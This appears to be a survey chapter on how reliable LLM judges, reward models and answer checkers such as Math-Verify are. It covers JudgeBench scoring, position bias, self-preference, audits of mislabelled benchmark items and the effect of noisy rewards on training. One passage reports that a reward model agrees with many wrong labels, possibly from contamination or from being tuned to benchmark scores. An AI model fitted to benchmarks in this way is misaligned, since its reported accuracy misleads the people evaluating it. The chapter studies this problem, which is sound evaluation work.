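JudgeBench takes its labels from an answer key, so a judge that shares GPT-4o's mistakes loses points. This is the opposite of the effect described earlier, where a reward model gains points by sharing the labeller's mistakes. Tan and colleagues regard the bias as confined to the model that wrote the responses, but closely related models may also lose some points, since their errors tend to overlap.

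### Two checks against one key

For MMLU-Pro, a program checked each response by looking for the chosen letter repeated five times, the format specified in the prompt. In one case GPT-4o picked the right option but wrote "IIIIi", and the program failed to recognise it. If such a response entered the benchmark as the worse one, both responses in the pair would be right. Tan and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the response and the reference answer, and asked it whether the response was correct. They discarded every response on which GPT-4o-mini and the program disagreed. The two agreed on 97.7% of 7,000 GPT-4o responses to MMLU-Pro questions, and manual inspection showed that the disagreements came from formatting.

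This procedure works well against formatting errors, because a program and a language model rarely misread the same format. A wrong reference answer can still reverse a label, because both checks compare the response with the same key.

Selecting questions with mixed results could increase the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose 14 of the 1,400 keys (1%) are wrong. If GPT-4o chooses the wrongly keyed option in some of its answers but not others for each of those 14 questions, they all pass the filter and make up 4% of the 347 that remain. This is the worst case, but it is more likely with multiple-choice questions than with open-ended mathematics.

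Lucky guesses are a subtler problem. The MMLU-Pro prompt included an instruction to take a best guess if GPT-4o could not find the answer. The 7,000 responses to 1,400 questions work out at five per question, and a model guessing at random among ten options has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five tries but not every time. Only 25% of all questions survived the filter, so questions where GPT-4o was guessing are probably overrepresented in the benchmark. In such a pair, the "better" response may reach the right letter through reasoning as poor as the other response's. The label is correct about the final answer, but a judge that only compares the two arguments has little basis for choosing between them.

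The coding pairs did not go through the second check. Their labels depend on test cases, and Gupta and Joshi report that unit tests, unlike math answer checkers, mostly err by accepting wrong programs.

### Scoring each pair in both orders

Many judges choose differently depending on which response comes first, a tendency known as position bias. Tan and colleagues ran each judge twice on every pair, swapping the order the second time. A judge earns credit if it picks the better response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong.

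The table gives some of the early results, as percentages.

| Judge or reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, writes its own answer first | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
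| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

Tan and colleagues understated GPT-4o's performance with the plain prompt when they described it as no better than random guessing. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict is right in both orders only 25% of the time, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. The 50% baseline applies to a judge that consistently follows an irrelevant rule, such as picking the response with more commas.

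The 50% baseline does apply to reward models, which score each response separately, so their verdicts can't change with the order. This affects one of the benchmark's better-known findings, that small reward models match or beat much larger judges. Skywork trained both a judge and a reward model on Llama 3.1 8B. The judge scored 53.4% and the reward model 62.3%. But the judge gave contradictory verdicts on 18.9% of pairs, and one of the two verdicts was right each time. Averaged over the two orders, its accuracy was 62.9%, so the whole gap comes from the scoring rule. The rule is still reasonable for judges, since a developer who runs a judge in only one order doesn't know which verdicts would flip.

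The set is small, so a score of 75% on the 56 mathematics pairs has a margin of error of about 11 points. To see whether size affected the ranking, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge set from 154 pairs to 770 and re-ran six judges. Scores moved by up to about four points, and the ranking stayed the same.

### Newer judges, and what chance correction adds

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges on JudgeBench, RewardBench and MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot responses. They ran the judges in March and April 2026, and switched off or limited built-in reasoning to make the models comparable. The table shows eight of the 21. Agreement is the share of a judge's verdicts, excluding ties, that match the label. Flips are the pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the two responses.

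| Judge | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench κ | JudgeBench flips | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 2.0% | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 2.2% | 2 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 15.6% | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 10.5% | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.1% | 0.545 | 18.8% | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 0.325 | 38.0% | 19 | 17 |
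| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.283 | 25.3% | 5 | 20 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 0.289 | 36.7% | 18 | 19 |

These agreement figures are more lenient than the original scores because they take one verdict per pair and leave out ties. GPT-4o scores 66.7% on this measure. Under the strict rule, which requires the judge to choose correctly in both orders of the pair, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 51.1% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. The improvement since 2024 is large on either measure.

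The column headed κ is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the verdicts and the labels were unrelated but each kept the same proportions of answers. The correction matters when one label is much more common than the other. A standard way of loading RewardBench for judges puts every better response first, so a judge that always chose the first response would score 100%. Kappa is zero for every judge on such data, because a good judge can't be distinguished from one that always chooses the first response. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

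When the two labels are equally common, kappa gives the same information as raw agreement on a different scale. Chance agreement is then one half, and κ = 2pₒ − 1, so agreement of 80% becomes 0.60 and the order of the judges doesn't change. The gap between agreement and kappa is just the judge's error rate, 1 − pₒ, though Norman and colleagues present it as evidence that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability.

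Norman and colleagues' largest gaps, 34 to 41 points, are on MT-Bench. They attribute these gaps to chance agreement among three balanced labels (first, second and tie), but the more likely cause is that they leave ties out of raw agreement and apparently count them in kappa. If the three labels were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the judges with that agreement had kappas of about 0.5.

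The same explanation fits the top of the JudgeBench table, where Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher agreement and Claude Opus 4.6 the higher kappa. If the labels are balanced and kappa counts ties as misses, Gemini would have called a tie on about 5% of pairs and Claude on about 2%. Claude would have picked the better response on roughly 94% of all pairs and Gemini on 92%. JudgeBench always labels one response as correct, so a tie is a failure and kappa gives the fairer ranking here.

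A few wrong labels in the answer keys made little difference when the best judges scored 60%, but they start to matter now that so few misses are left. If 4% of the labels were wrong, as in the worst case above, a flawless judge would score 96%, and many of the best judges' remaining "errors" could be mistakes in the key. Finding out would require checking the disputed questions.

### Position bias and changing ranks

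A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be unreliable, because repeating a judgment reveals random variation but not a consistent bias. Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first response, over both orders. For Qwen 3 8B it was 19.2 points, so one position won about 69% of the time. Yet when they repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B had the most stable verdicts of any judge they tested for consistency, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

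Swapping the order also misses some errors, because a judge may be wrong both times. In a benchmark of their own, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of items. It was right both times on 61.0% of items and wrong both times on 19.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong both times on 1.6%.

Flips are more common on harder material. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench pairs, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A plausible reason is that JudgeBench pairs have a right answer, which a strong judge can work out, while many MT-Bench pairs compare two acceptable responses.

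Ranks also depend on the benchmark. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Some of this movement is noise. The kappas span 13.5 points on MT-Bench, compared with 60 on JudgeBench, so a tiny difference on MT-Bench can change a rank by several places. But Llama's drop in kappa, from 0.465 on MT-Bench to 0.283 on JudgeBench, is too large to dismiss as noise. A judge that predicts which chatbot response people will like may be unable to tell which solution is correct.

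### Judging without the reference answer

JudgeBench uses the answer key only to make the labels. The judge sees only the question and the two responses, as it would when labelling new problems that have no key. The results therefore bear directly on whether judges can supply labels for a benchmark. Judges that can see the reference answer have an easier task, closer to matching than to solving.

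A judge without an answer key has to work out the answer itself or find a fault in the reasoning. Tan and colleagues compared how well four models solved the JudgeBench questions with how well they judged the pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. All four models scored higher as judges than as solvers in mathematics, and lower in coding. GPT-4o's solving rate partly reflects the selection of questions that it answers inconsistently, and four models are a small sample.

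Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found the same link between solving and judging accuracy across 11 judges. The correlation was 0.80 on MATH-500, 0.71 on a test of factual knowledge and 0.90 on a set of programming tasks.

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges the harder task of deciding whether both, one or neither of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The judges recognised more than 95% of the cases in which both were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. When exactly one was correct, Llama 3.1 70B recognised this 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 72% on competition problems. The problem-solving ability of the judge and of the two models that wrote the solutions accounted for 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy.

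Part of that accuracy came from recognising the better solver. Judges' accuracy was high, sometimes approaching 100%, when the stronger model was right and the weaker one wrong, but it was often below 20% when the weaker model was right. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. They could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. This is a reason to take both responses from one model, as JudgeBench does. It doesn't prove that the judges ignored the reasoning, since a flawed solution may also be worded differently.

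The same bias helps when the aim is to rank models. Stephan and colleagues compared two models at a time by counting whose solutions the judge chose more often, and all the large judges they tested picked the better model every time. The judges were much less useful for individual problems, where using one to choose between two solutions improved on the better solver by less than one percentage point on average. It was better to have the judge solve the problem too and take a majority vote among the three answers, which did at least as well on average as the judge's choices for every judge in this comparison. This fits the earlier arithmetic on votes over final answers.

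### When a judge prefers its own answer

Earlier studies found that language models favour their own responses, and that larger models do so more. Most of these studies used tasks such as summarising, where nobody could say whether the preference was justified. Chen and colleagues used problems with known answers. They had each judge compare its own response with those of seven other models, then examined the pairs in which exactly one response was right.

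Most self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a MATH-500 problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases. Both figures can hold if the judge's solution is usually the right one. For example, if it is the right one in 960 of 1,000 pairs, the judge might prefer its own solution in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40. Then 97% of its self-preferences would be correct, but it would fail to recognise its own mistake 85% of the time.

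The 40 cases matter most for labelling because the judge's errors in them match a generator's. Calling this "preference" may be misleading. A judge that works through the problem again is likely to repeat its mistake, find that its earlier solution matches, and reject the other. It might accept a different model's solution with the same wrong answer just as readily. Comparing how a judge rates its own wrong solutions with how it rates other models' solutions that reach the same answers would distinguish preference from repeated error. If the cause is repeated error, hiding who wrote each response won't help, but more careful reasoning could. Chen and colleagues found that judges that reasoned at length before the verdict chose their own wrong solutions less often.

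### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated problem difficulty from the strength of the model that wrote the solution. They used 15 models as both generators and judges on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions in other subjects. A judge saw one solution at a time and accepted or rejected it.

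Problem difficulty mainly affected how judges assessed correct solutions. Judges rejected more of these on hard problems, often because they had worked out their own answer and got it wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the false rejects contained such a mistake. Gupta and Joshi, drawing on the same study, report a false-reject rate of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest.

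The generator's strength mainly affected how often judges caught wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, and a judge can spot these errors without solving the problem. A strong model more often overlooks a case early on and then reasons consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for surface errors and found fewer of them as generators improved.

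Imperfect answer checking could exaggerate the fall. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of all solutions, those make up about 2% of the "wrong" solutions from a model that fails half the time, but 20% of those from a model that truly fails 4% of the time. A judge that correctly accepts them would appear to have missed errors. Zhou and colleagues added a language model to their checker to reduce such cases, and even if 20% of the "wrong" solutions were mislabelled, that could not explain a fall from 68% to 17%.

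Suppose a generator solves 60% of problems and the judge used for labelling accepts 95% of its correct solutions. If the judge catches 68% of the wrong ones, 18% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If it catches only 17%, then 37% are wrong, barely better than the 40% before filtering. A larger judge may not help much. On hard mathematics problems, judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65% as their solving ability rose, where guessing would give 50%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models solve many more of the problems, so the levels are out of date. The mechanism should still apply to problems at the limit of what current models can solve.

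### Changing only the writer of the wrong answers

In the comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, the solutions can differ in every way. Li and colleagues reported a more controlled test in October 2026. Each item in their benchmark pairs a correct answer with a flawed one, in which GPT-4o planted a single error: a false fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. For 200 items, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the flawed answer instead and kept the questions, correct answers and instructions the same.

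All seven judges did worse on all five measures, by 17.8 points on average. The largest fall was 40 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on false facts. GPT-4o had rated the flawed answers in the two versions as almost equally subtle, with averages of 3.82 and 3.88 out of 5. A model's estimate of how hard an error is to find is evidently a poor substitute for testing judges on it.

The judges ranked in mostly the same order on both versions. The rank correlation between the two versions was 1.00 for false facts, 0.91 for reversed logic, 0.84 for exaggeration and 0.93 for being right in both orders. It was only 0.25 for missing qualifications, where the judges' scores on Claude's version were within 10 points of each other and each score was based on 50 items.

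Some of the 17.8 points may come from a change of writer rather than from subtler errors. GPT-4o had written or expanded most of the correct answers as well as the original flawed ones, but Claude wrote the new flawed ones. Judges that favoured Claude's prose would therefore have chosen the flawed answer more often. Having Claude rewrite the correct answers too would show how much this matters.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do worse for judging its own flawed answers. Its average fall was about 10 points, the smallest of the seven, compared with 24 for GPT-4o. On JudgeBench's alternative pairs, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost far more than GPT-4o. The results probably differ because the errors arose differently. JudgeBench selects questions that the model writing the answers cannot answer reliably, whereas here the model was given the correct answer and deliberately altered it. If so, models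 judge their own pairs worse because they also find the questions hard as judges, and recognising their own style has little effect.

A JudgeBench score of 96% therefore applies to mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024. Builders can rerun the pipeline with a newer model, since it needs only questions with reference answers. The replication suggests that scores would then fall, but the ranking of judges would change less. The ranking would need the most caution near the model that wrote the new pairs, because the filter would again select the questions on which that model is least reliable.

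## Wrong labels found in published benchmarks, and their effects

Rechecking every label in a large benchmark by hand would take too long, so Land and Bikel (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*) used models' answers to look for suspect labels. A label is probably wrong if weak models tend to agree with it and strong models tend to reject it.

The audit covers 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test reward models and judges: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions written by experts) and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K. The answers came from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, six of them reward models.

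### How item response theory finds a suspect label

Item response theory comes from psychological testing. It starts from a table of right and wrong answers and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a simple version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. If b is 0 and a is 2, a weak model with ability −1 succeeds 12% of the time and a strong one with ability 1 succeeds 88%.

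Land and Bikel used a longer version with a floor, c, and a ceiling, d:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

"Success" here means agreeing with the benchmark's label. The floor accounts for guessing, which succeeds half the time on a pair. The ceiling is how often an extremely strong model would agree with the label, and it should be close to 1 if the label is right. In the example above, with a floor of 0.5, agreement rises from 56% for the weak model to 94% for the strong one if the ceiling is 1, but falls from 44% to 6% if the ceiling is 0.

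Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, with the ceiling set to 1 and then to 0. They flagged an item if the second fit matched the answers better. This separates wrong labels from hard questions, because strong models still do better than weak ones on a hard question with a correct label.

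They flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they could analyse, or 4.6%. They also had GPT-5.4 review every item outside GPQA, giving it up to three arguments for the label and up to three against, all written by strong models. GPT-5.4 classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective (meaning both responses were acceptable), compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspect items, 95% of those that were not subjective had wrong labels.

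Most of this precision comes from the strong models' disagreement with the labels rather than from the statistics. Ranking items only by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label gave 91.5% on the same measure. Because there are so many unflagged items, the 3% amounts to about 550 doubtful labels, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. The flags therefore caught only a little over half of the doubtful labels that GPT-5.4 identified.

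Land and Bikel also read every item above a stricter threshold, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 had detected many real failures but had sometimes defended a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

### Which labelling methods drew the most flags

The table groups some of the results by how the builders made the labels. The audit's copies of JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 are smaller than the published sets.

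| Items | Source of the labels | Analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH, multiple choice | Original reference answers | 6,157 | 26 (0.4%) |
| RewardBench, reasoning | Unit tests and human step labels | 1,120 | 4 (0.4%) |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | Match with the reference answer | 3,974 | 76 (2%) |
| RM-Bench, code | Unit tests | 1,729 | 196 (11%) |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | Majority answer, then a hand check | 147 | 13 (9%) |
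| RewardBench 2, factual accuracy | Agreement between two judges | 380 | 37 (10%) |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | MMLU-Pro answer key | 97 | 14 (14%) |
| RM-Bench, chat, hardest style pairings | Errors planted in one response | 349 | 112 (32%) |

These rates show how many labels are suspect, not how many are wrong. RM-Bench repeats each pair in several styles, so one bad pair can produce several flags. The seven most suspect items in RewardBench 2 mathematics include false alarms, where strong models split their choices between the labelled response and a near-duplicate or more complete one. Even so, the two kinds of answer matching, in the first and third rows, produced far fewer flags than unit tests or agreement between judges.

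The hand check of RewardBench 2 missed at least one wrong label. A user asked to solve t + c = −(1/C) ln|cv + 9.806| for v, where c and C are different constants. The response labelled correct confuses the two constants, while a response labelled wrong keeps them distinct and reaches v = (e^(−C(t+c)) − 9.806)/c. Every general-purpose language model in the audit rejected this label.

### Three causes, with examples

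The most common cause of wrong labels is a mechanical labelling rule that measures something other than quality. In one JudgeBench problem, the task is to find the sum of all integer values of (7n + 12)/(2n + 3) for integer n, then write the letter of the correct option five times in a row. Both responses correctly found 14, which is option E, but one boxed the number 14 and gave no letter, and the other wrote eight Es. The pair therefore compares two correct solutions that differ only in how they broke the format.

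Labels from unit tests can be wrong in a similar way. In one RM-Bench programming item, a JavaScript function has to return two counts. The response labelled better ends with "return (evenCount, oddCount)", which in JavaScript returns only the second count. The response labelled worse correctly returns both in an array.

RM-Bench's concise versions caused many of the flags in chat. Some are so short that they no longer answer the request, such as a single sentence describing a sorting algorithm when the user wanted working code. Some of the choices scored as wrong in chat were therefore reasonable preferences for a usable answer, which weakens RM-Bench's evidence of style bias. The objection is much weaker in mathematics, where Land and Bikel flagged only 3% of the hardest style pairings.

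Other errors came unchanged from an older dataset. A GSM8K problem says that Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but GSM8K has 150, apparently because its solution counts only one apple a day for Nancy. The multiple-choice version marks 150 as correct and doesn't include 240 as an option.

One JudgeBench item labels one wrong response as better than another because it inherited an incorrect answer from MMLU-Pro. The question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along the curve y = 180 − x²/45 before it lands. The distance is the integral of √(1 + (2x/45)²) from x = 0 to 90, which is 209.1 metres. The original textbook problem had this answer, but MMLU-Pro marked 198.7 as correct when it converted the problem to ten options. Both GPT-4o responses set up the integral correctly, then choose an option without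 evaluating it. One chooses 198.7 and the other 202.7, so JudgeBench labels the first as better.

The third group of items has no single defensible answer. In one GSM8K problem, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. The total for three paid hours could be 15 + 30 + 30 = $75 or 15 + 30 + 60 = $105. GSM8K's label is $75, but most models answer $105. Another item asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is undefined in the real numbers but 4i√5 in the complex numbers. The benchmark accepts only the complex answer.

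Rewriting a question can also make it ambiguous. One virology question originally had four options, and the correct one was that viruses most often kill a cell by triggering its self-destruction. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by a language model, including one that describes the cell bursting. Textbooks support that answer equally well, so the question now has two good answers.

### A reward model that agrees with the wrong labels

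Land and Bikel then measured how often models agreed with the flagged labels in the preference benchmarks. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of them, while the other reward models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model belongs to the family that led the trained reward models on RewardBench 2 mathematics.

Agreeing with wrong labels can raise a model's score, as the agreement formula in the first section implies. If 5% of the labels in a set of pairs are wrong, a model that agrees with 78% of the wrong labels scores 2.8 points above its true accuracy, and one that agrees with 38% scores 1.2 points below. Two reward models with the same true accuracy could therefore score four points apart.

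One possible explanation is contamination, since the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which may have included some of the benchmark items. Another is that its developers tuned their data or chose between versions using scores on these benchmarks. The model might also have learned the same rules of thumb that produced the labels, without seeing the items. Skywork hasn't released the training data for this generation, so nobody outside the company can check for overlap.

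The pattern doesn't appear on the multiple-choice benchmarks, which rules out a general tendency to accept wrong answers but fits all three explanations. New pairs built with the same faulty rules could help to distinguish between them. A model that had learned the rules should still agree with the wrong labels, while one that had memorised particular items should not.

### Errors the audit cannot detect

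If the labeller and the strong models all made the same mistake, agreement with the wrong label would rise with model ability, as it does for a correct label, and the audit would not flag the item. The audit also set aside 1,685 items on which all the general-purpose models gave the same answer. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 of these on which the models rejected the label. The models accepted the label on nearly all the others, and any errors there remain undetected.

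Checking with GPT-5.4 doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-5.4 is also a strong model and may make the same mistakes. Removing it from the 114 models left the ranking of suspect items almost unchanged, but the remaining models may still share its errors. The 3% figure for unflagged items is therefore better read as the share of labels that GPT-5.4 disagrees with than as an error rate.

False alarms are also possible. On a question with a tempting wrong option, weak models may guess at random while strong ones converge on that option. Land and Bikel suspect that this explains the six flagged questions in GPQA Diamond, whose wrong options are deliberately plausible. They assumed that all the GPQA labels were correct, so these six count as false alarms in the 81% figure.

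The method is also less accurate with fewer models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspect items had wrong labels, again excluding subjective ones. With 29 models the figure was 90%, and with seven it was 71%.

### Why a check of 50 tasks found almost no errors

The results of a smaller check were much more favourable to RewardBench. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, turned 40 chat models into reward models and sampled 50 of the tasks that their ten best most often got wrong. Three annotators, all senior doctoral students in computer science who specialised in language processing, judged each task. Their majority verdict matched the benchmark's label on 49 of the 50.

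This result may not contradict the audit, even though wrong labels should be common among the tasks that good models fail. The models in this check were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and the audit flags items on which weaker models tend to agree with the label and stronger ones reject it. The small reward models may therefore have accepted many of the wrong labels, and the tasks they often failed may have been hard for them rather than mislabeled.

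The two results are also numerically compatible. The audit flagged 86 of the 2,126 RewardBench items it analysed, or 4%, so a random sample of 50 would contain about two flagged items. Finding one error in 50 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 11%. The results hardly conflict on reasoning, because the audit flagged only four reasoning items.

The annotators could also have missed errors outside their field. In one flagged RewardBench item, about making dye from lichen, the response labelled better attributes the colours of some lichens to betalains, which occur in plants such as beets but not in lichens. A language-processing specialist who didn't look this up could easily prefer that response. On a subjective item, an annotator who must choose will agree with the label about half the time.

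Both results can therefore be right. Ahrabian and colleagues showed that most of their reward models' frequent failures were real, which is what they needed to know. They go too far in concluding that this establishes the quality of RewardBench, and their check does not apply to JudgeBench or RM-Bench, where the audit found higher rates.

### Random errors in training

Developers also use automatic labels to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a checker rewards those whose final answer matches the reference answer. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

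Let ρ⁺ be the checker's false-accept rate and ρ⁻ its false-reject rate, and suppose that the errors are otherwise random. A correct solution then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one ρ⁺, so the difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as J is positive, training still favours correct solutions, though more slowly. If 40% of rewards are flipped, J is 0.2. At 50%, J is zero and the reward carries no information about correctness.

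Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training with clean rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.82% to 75.85%. With the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, the model still reached 72.02%, but with them flipped on half, it did not learn.

Other models and set-ups tolerated less reward noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another study they review, flipping the rewards of whole groups of solutions lowered performance by less than 2 points at rates up to 15%, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

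### Wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes

Errors in model-generated labels are rarely random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a more realistic case by using a model's own wrong answers as reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different proportions of these wrong answers and measured its accuracy on competition problems.

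They began with data from an earlier study, which had reported that training on entirely wrong answers did almost as well as training on correct ones. Eight of the 20 "wrong" answers they sampled were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one recorded, and in other cases the checker did not recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and a second GPT-5 model as judge, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems. They then read 100 of the judge's decisions and found no errors.

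With the cleaned data, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong training answers rose. Averaged over the test sets, it was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A model trained only on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When half the answers were wrong, five modified training algorithms, including one given the true error rates, failed to recover the lost accuracy.

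The seating problem shows why these errors do more harm than arbitrary wrong labels. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions, and six mistakenly give 1/3. If the reference answer is also 1/3, training reinforces those six and discourages the correct ones. If the reference is an arbitrary wrong answer such as 7/11, probably none of the solutions match it, so all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhu and Kang saw signs of this reinforcement. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and its solutions became shorter and less varied.

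Replacing every reference answer with a random number was worse still, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This is consistent with the tolerance for random flips, because here the rewards contained no information about the correct answer. Chance matches may also have harmed the model. The training method scales rewards within each group, so a single match among 16 solutions gets a weight of about 3.9, and training strongly reinforces whatever that solution did.

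For benchmarks with a few per cent of wrong labels, the loss of 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels is more relevant than the loss at 100%. But that figure comes from one model, which Gupta and Joshi note may have seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. Real errors can be far more common in other fields. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of the 600 examples they checked and corrected from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals.

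Human labelling errors can contradict what a model already tends to prefer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited HH-RLHF, a collection of about 160,000 human-labelled pairs of chatbot responses, and used a language model to confirm suspected errors. A model trained on the full set preferred the response labelled as better in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of pairs with confirmed errors. It mostly did not learn the wrong labels, and repairing or removing them raised its accuracy on the original test set by only half a point, from 68.45% to 68.96%. Some of this disagreement may come from how the errors were selected, since the language model that confirmed them probably shares many preferences with the trained model.

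## Math-Verify and other programs that compare answers

Land and Bikel's audit flagged few labels that came from matching final answers. But a program needs rules to treat 1/2, 0.5 and 12/24 as the same number, and no set of rules covers every way of writing an answer.

### From a written solution to a verdict

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source Python library, checks an answer in three steps. It first searches the response with text patterns, in order from the most specific answer formats to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the library tries the last match first, and it keeps the first candidate it can read as mathematics.

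In the second step, Math-Verify strips units and stray spaces and fixes common errors in LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models usually write mathematics. It then converts the result into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The third step compares this expression with the reference answer, first as text and then as a number to a set precision. If neither comparison finds a match, Math-Verify subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero.

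Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and four solutions write their answers differently.

| Extracted answer | Same text | Same number | Difference simplifies to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12/24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2. | If tidying removes the full stop | If the parser can read it | If the parser can read it |

The fourth answer is correct but comes at the end of a sentence, so whether the program accepts it depends on how it cleans up the text. The program needs algebra to match answers such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, which have no single numerical value.

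Rules that accept more formats can introduce new errors. Math-Verify turns "10 cm" into 10, and a rule that did the same to "10 m" would accept an answer in the wrong unit. On multiple-choice questions, a search for a single letter can mistake the "A" that begins an ordinary sentence for the chosen option.

Some of Math-Verify's strictness is deliberate. If the reference answer is the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 by default, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn credit by repeating it. It accepts the interval as a response when the inequality is the reference. Passing the two answers in the wrong order can therefore change the label.

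Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much changing the checker can affect scores. The leaderboard's old program looked for the answer inside a fixed closing sentence and often missed answers in other formats. When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 submitted models on 1,324 hard problems with Math-Verify, the average score rose by 4.66 points. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores because they usually put the answer in a LaTeX box, which the old program couldn't read. Higher scores alone don't prove that the new checker is better, since a program that accepted every answer would raise them further. Measuring its errors requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

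### Rewriting correct answers to test the checker

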